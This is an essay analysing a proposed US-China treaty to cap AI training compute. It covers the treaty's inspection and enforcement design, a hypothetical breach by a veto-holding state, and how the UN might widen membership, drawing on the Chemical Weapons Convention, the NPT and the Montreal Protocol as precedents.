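The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, and at first they would be its only members. The Council could act only when both agreed. It would appoint the head of a technical body that tracked chips, coordinated inspections and proposed changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. A company planning a training run in the monitored range would need written approval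 from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Other countries could join the treaty and suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them.

Enforcement would begin with complaints, extra monitoring and sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a dangerous project could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, so members could not agree to widen the right to use force.

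The UN has a small part in this plan, mainly as a place to appeal for action before anyone uses force. Scher and colleagues argue that giving control to the two strongest AI powers is realistic and allows quick decisions. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist and that the United States would have to give up its lead in AI. People who think the risk of extinction is much lower than they do will find these sacrifices far too great. The draft is still useful because it is specific enough to test against a hard case.

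### What happens if a veto-holding country cheats?

Suppose the draft treaty is in force and Brazil has joined it. A whistleblower tells Brazilian officials that a data centre in Nevada is secretly training a model with 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit. The same steps would apply if the site were in China.

Brazil sends its complaint to Washington, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. It replies that the building is an ordinary cloud computing centre.

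Brazil then asks for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The Executive Council must approve this by consensus, so the United States can block it. The Council would also need US agreement to formally find that the United States had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's own executive council vote to stop it.

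A violator could also complete most of the training run before inspectors arrived. A site with 32,000 H100 chips could finish the run in about nine days. Even if the United States agreed to an inspection, it could take five days to explain itself and another 24 hours to let inspectors in, by which time the run would be about two thirds complete.

Brazil can go to the UN without the Executive Council's permission. Any UN member may bring a dispute to the Security Council, and putting it on the agenda is a procedural decision, which no country can veto. But if the United States then votes against an investigation, the resolution fails even if the other 14 Security Council members support it. A resolution imposing sanctions would face the same veto.

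| Step | Who decides | Can Washington stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request an explanation | Brazil | No, but it can give an evasive answer |
| Inspect the site | The United States and China together | Yes |
| Debate the case in the Security Council | Any nine Council members | No |
| Order a UN investigation or sanctions | Nine Council members without a veto | Yes |
| Condemn the United States in the General Assembly | Two thirds of members voting | No, but the resolution does not bind anyone |
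| Impose national penalties | Each government | No |

The General Assembly would then debate the case, as it has had to do within ten working days of a Security Council veto since 2022. The debate would make the American position public, and the Assembly could recommend sanctions, but each government would decide for itself whether to impose them.

National penalties are therefore the main ones left. The EU could keep the company's products off its market. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could withhold chips or the equipment to make them. These are serious penalties, but all four depend on American military or political support and would hesitate to use them. Brazil could do little by itself.

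China could do more. Under the draft treaty, it would receive everything the technical body learned and run its own verification programme. It could resume large training runs, which would punish the United States but also end the halt the treaty was meant to protect. It could also sabotage the site, but that would risk a wider conflict between two nuclear powers. Enforcement against one rival therefore depends on the other, and the international body mainly supplies evidence.

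A better draft could remove some of the obstacles. Inspections could go ahead unless most members objected, independent experts could decide whether a breach had occurred, and members could agree in advance on trade penalties that needed no further vote. These changes would make the complaint much harder to stop, but Washington and Beijing would find the treaty harder to accept because other countries could outvote them.

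### Could the rivals agree first and the UN open the deal later?

Some of these problems would be smaller if the United States and China first made a deal that both wanted to keep. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance as moving on three levels: coalitions of like-minded states, the narrow American-Chinese deal on incidents, and the UN's universal processes, where the first two might eventually come together. Scher and colleagues sketch one possible scenario in which Washington and Beijing start with a joint declaration and other states gradually join.

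Belfield proposes a different order, in which the United States and its allies build institutions first and seek agreements with adversaries later. This is easier to start, since allies already share information and test models together. But the longer they go on without China, the more likely China is to see the institutions as an American project that it had no part in designing. Starting with the United States and China means taking on the hardest relationship first, but it leaves fewer settled rules for either to reject.

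Incident reporting is the best place to try a UN role. Washington and Beijing would agree on a definition of reportable incidents and publish it. The General Assembly could recommend that definition to all states, and the UN could add AI contacts to its directory of cyber contacts. This would require no new treaty, and the two rivals could keep their messages to each other private.

The United States and China have given the UN little to work with so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes nearly identical sentences published by the White House and China's State Council about creating a channel, but neither sentence defines what counts as an incident.

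A limit on training would need to be open to other countries, because a halt by the United States and China alone would clearly not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The exact figures are uncertain.

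The Security Council could bind every UN member to such a deal, but Britain, France and Russia would each have a veto. At the Council's meeting in September 2026, the French foreign minister called for common rules within the UN and a global governance mechanism, Xinhua reported in Chinese. Britain's foreign secretary wanted governments to ensure that AI was safe and companies were transparent. Russia's representative said that states should set their own controls and that any dialogue must rest on consensus. Russia might therefore block a binding resolution even if Washington and Beijing both supported it. A treaty that countries could join one by one would avoid that veto.

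Many governments would also resent rules that two powers had written for them. The NPT attracted members partly by promising them peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement would probably need a similar offer, such as access to chips for medicine and public services. It would probably also need to give later members a real chance to change the rules.

### Is universal membership worth a weaker text?

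Camelli and de Mooij argue that the UN's main advantage is legitimacy. The OECD and the G7 can work faster, but most countries have no vote in either. A Kenyan regulator can more easily defend a definition Kenya helped negotiate than one that came from Washington or Beijing.

Universal membership also helps because many data centres are in countries that build few frontier models. Camelli and de Mooij cite a 2025 ITU report that found that the United States, China and the EU together had over half of the world's most powerful data centres. India had at least five computing hubs and Japan at least four. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. The US and Chinese governments could therefore reach many foreign sites through their own companies, but an inspector would still need the host country's permission to enter.

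The same report found that more than 150 countries had no such data centres. A limit on training could therefore start with the 40 or so that had them, plus the few that make advanced chips and equipment. The others would matter later, because a company might move its chips to a country outside the agreement. Belfield calls this a "compute haven", by analogy with tax havens.

When every country is included, each can ask for something to be removed from a proposal. This matters little for a scientific report, which governments do not negotiate, or for a contact list, which each country can join separately, but it matters much more for a text that limits what a company may build. The Montreal Protocol suggests a way to avoid this problem, since it began with a small group of countries that agreed on limits and restricted trade with outsiders. If the countries with large data centres and chip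 factories did the same, the UN could help bring in the rest without needing every country to agree on the first draft.
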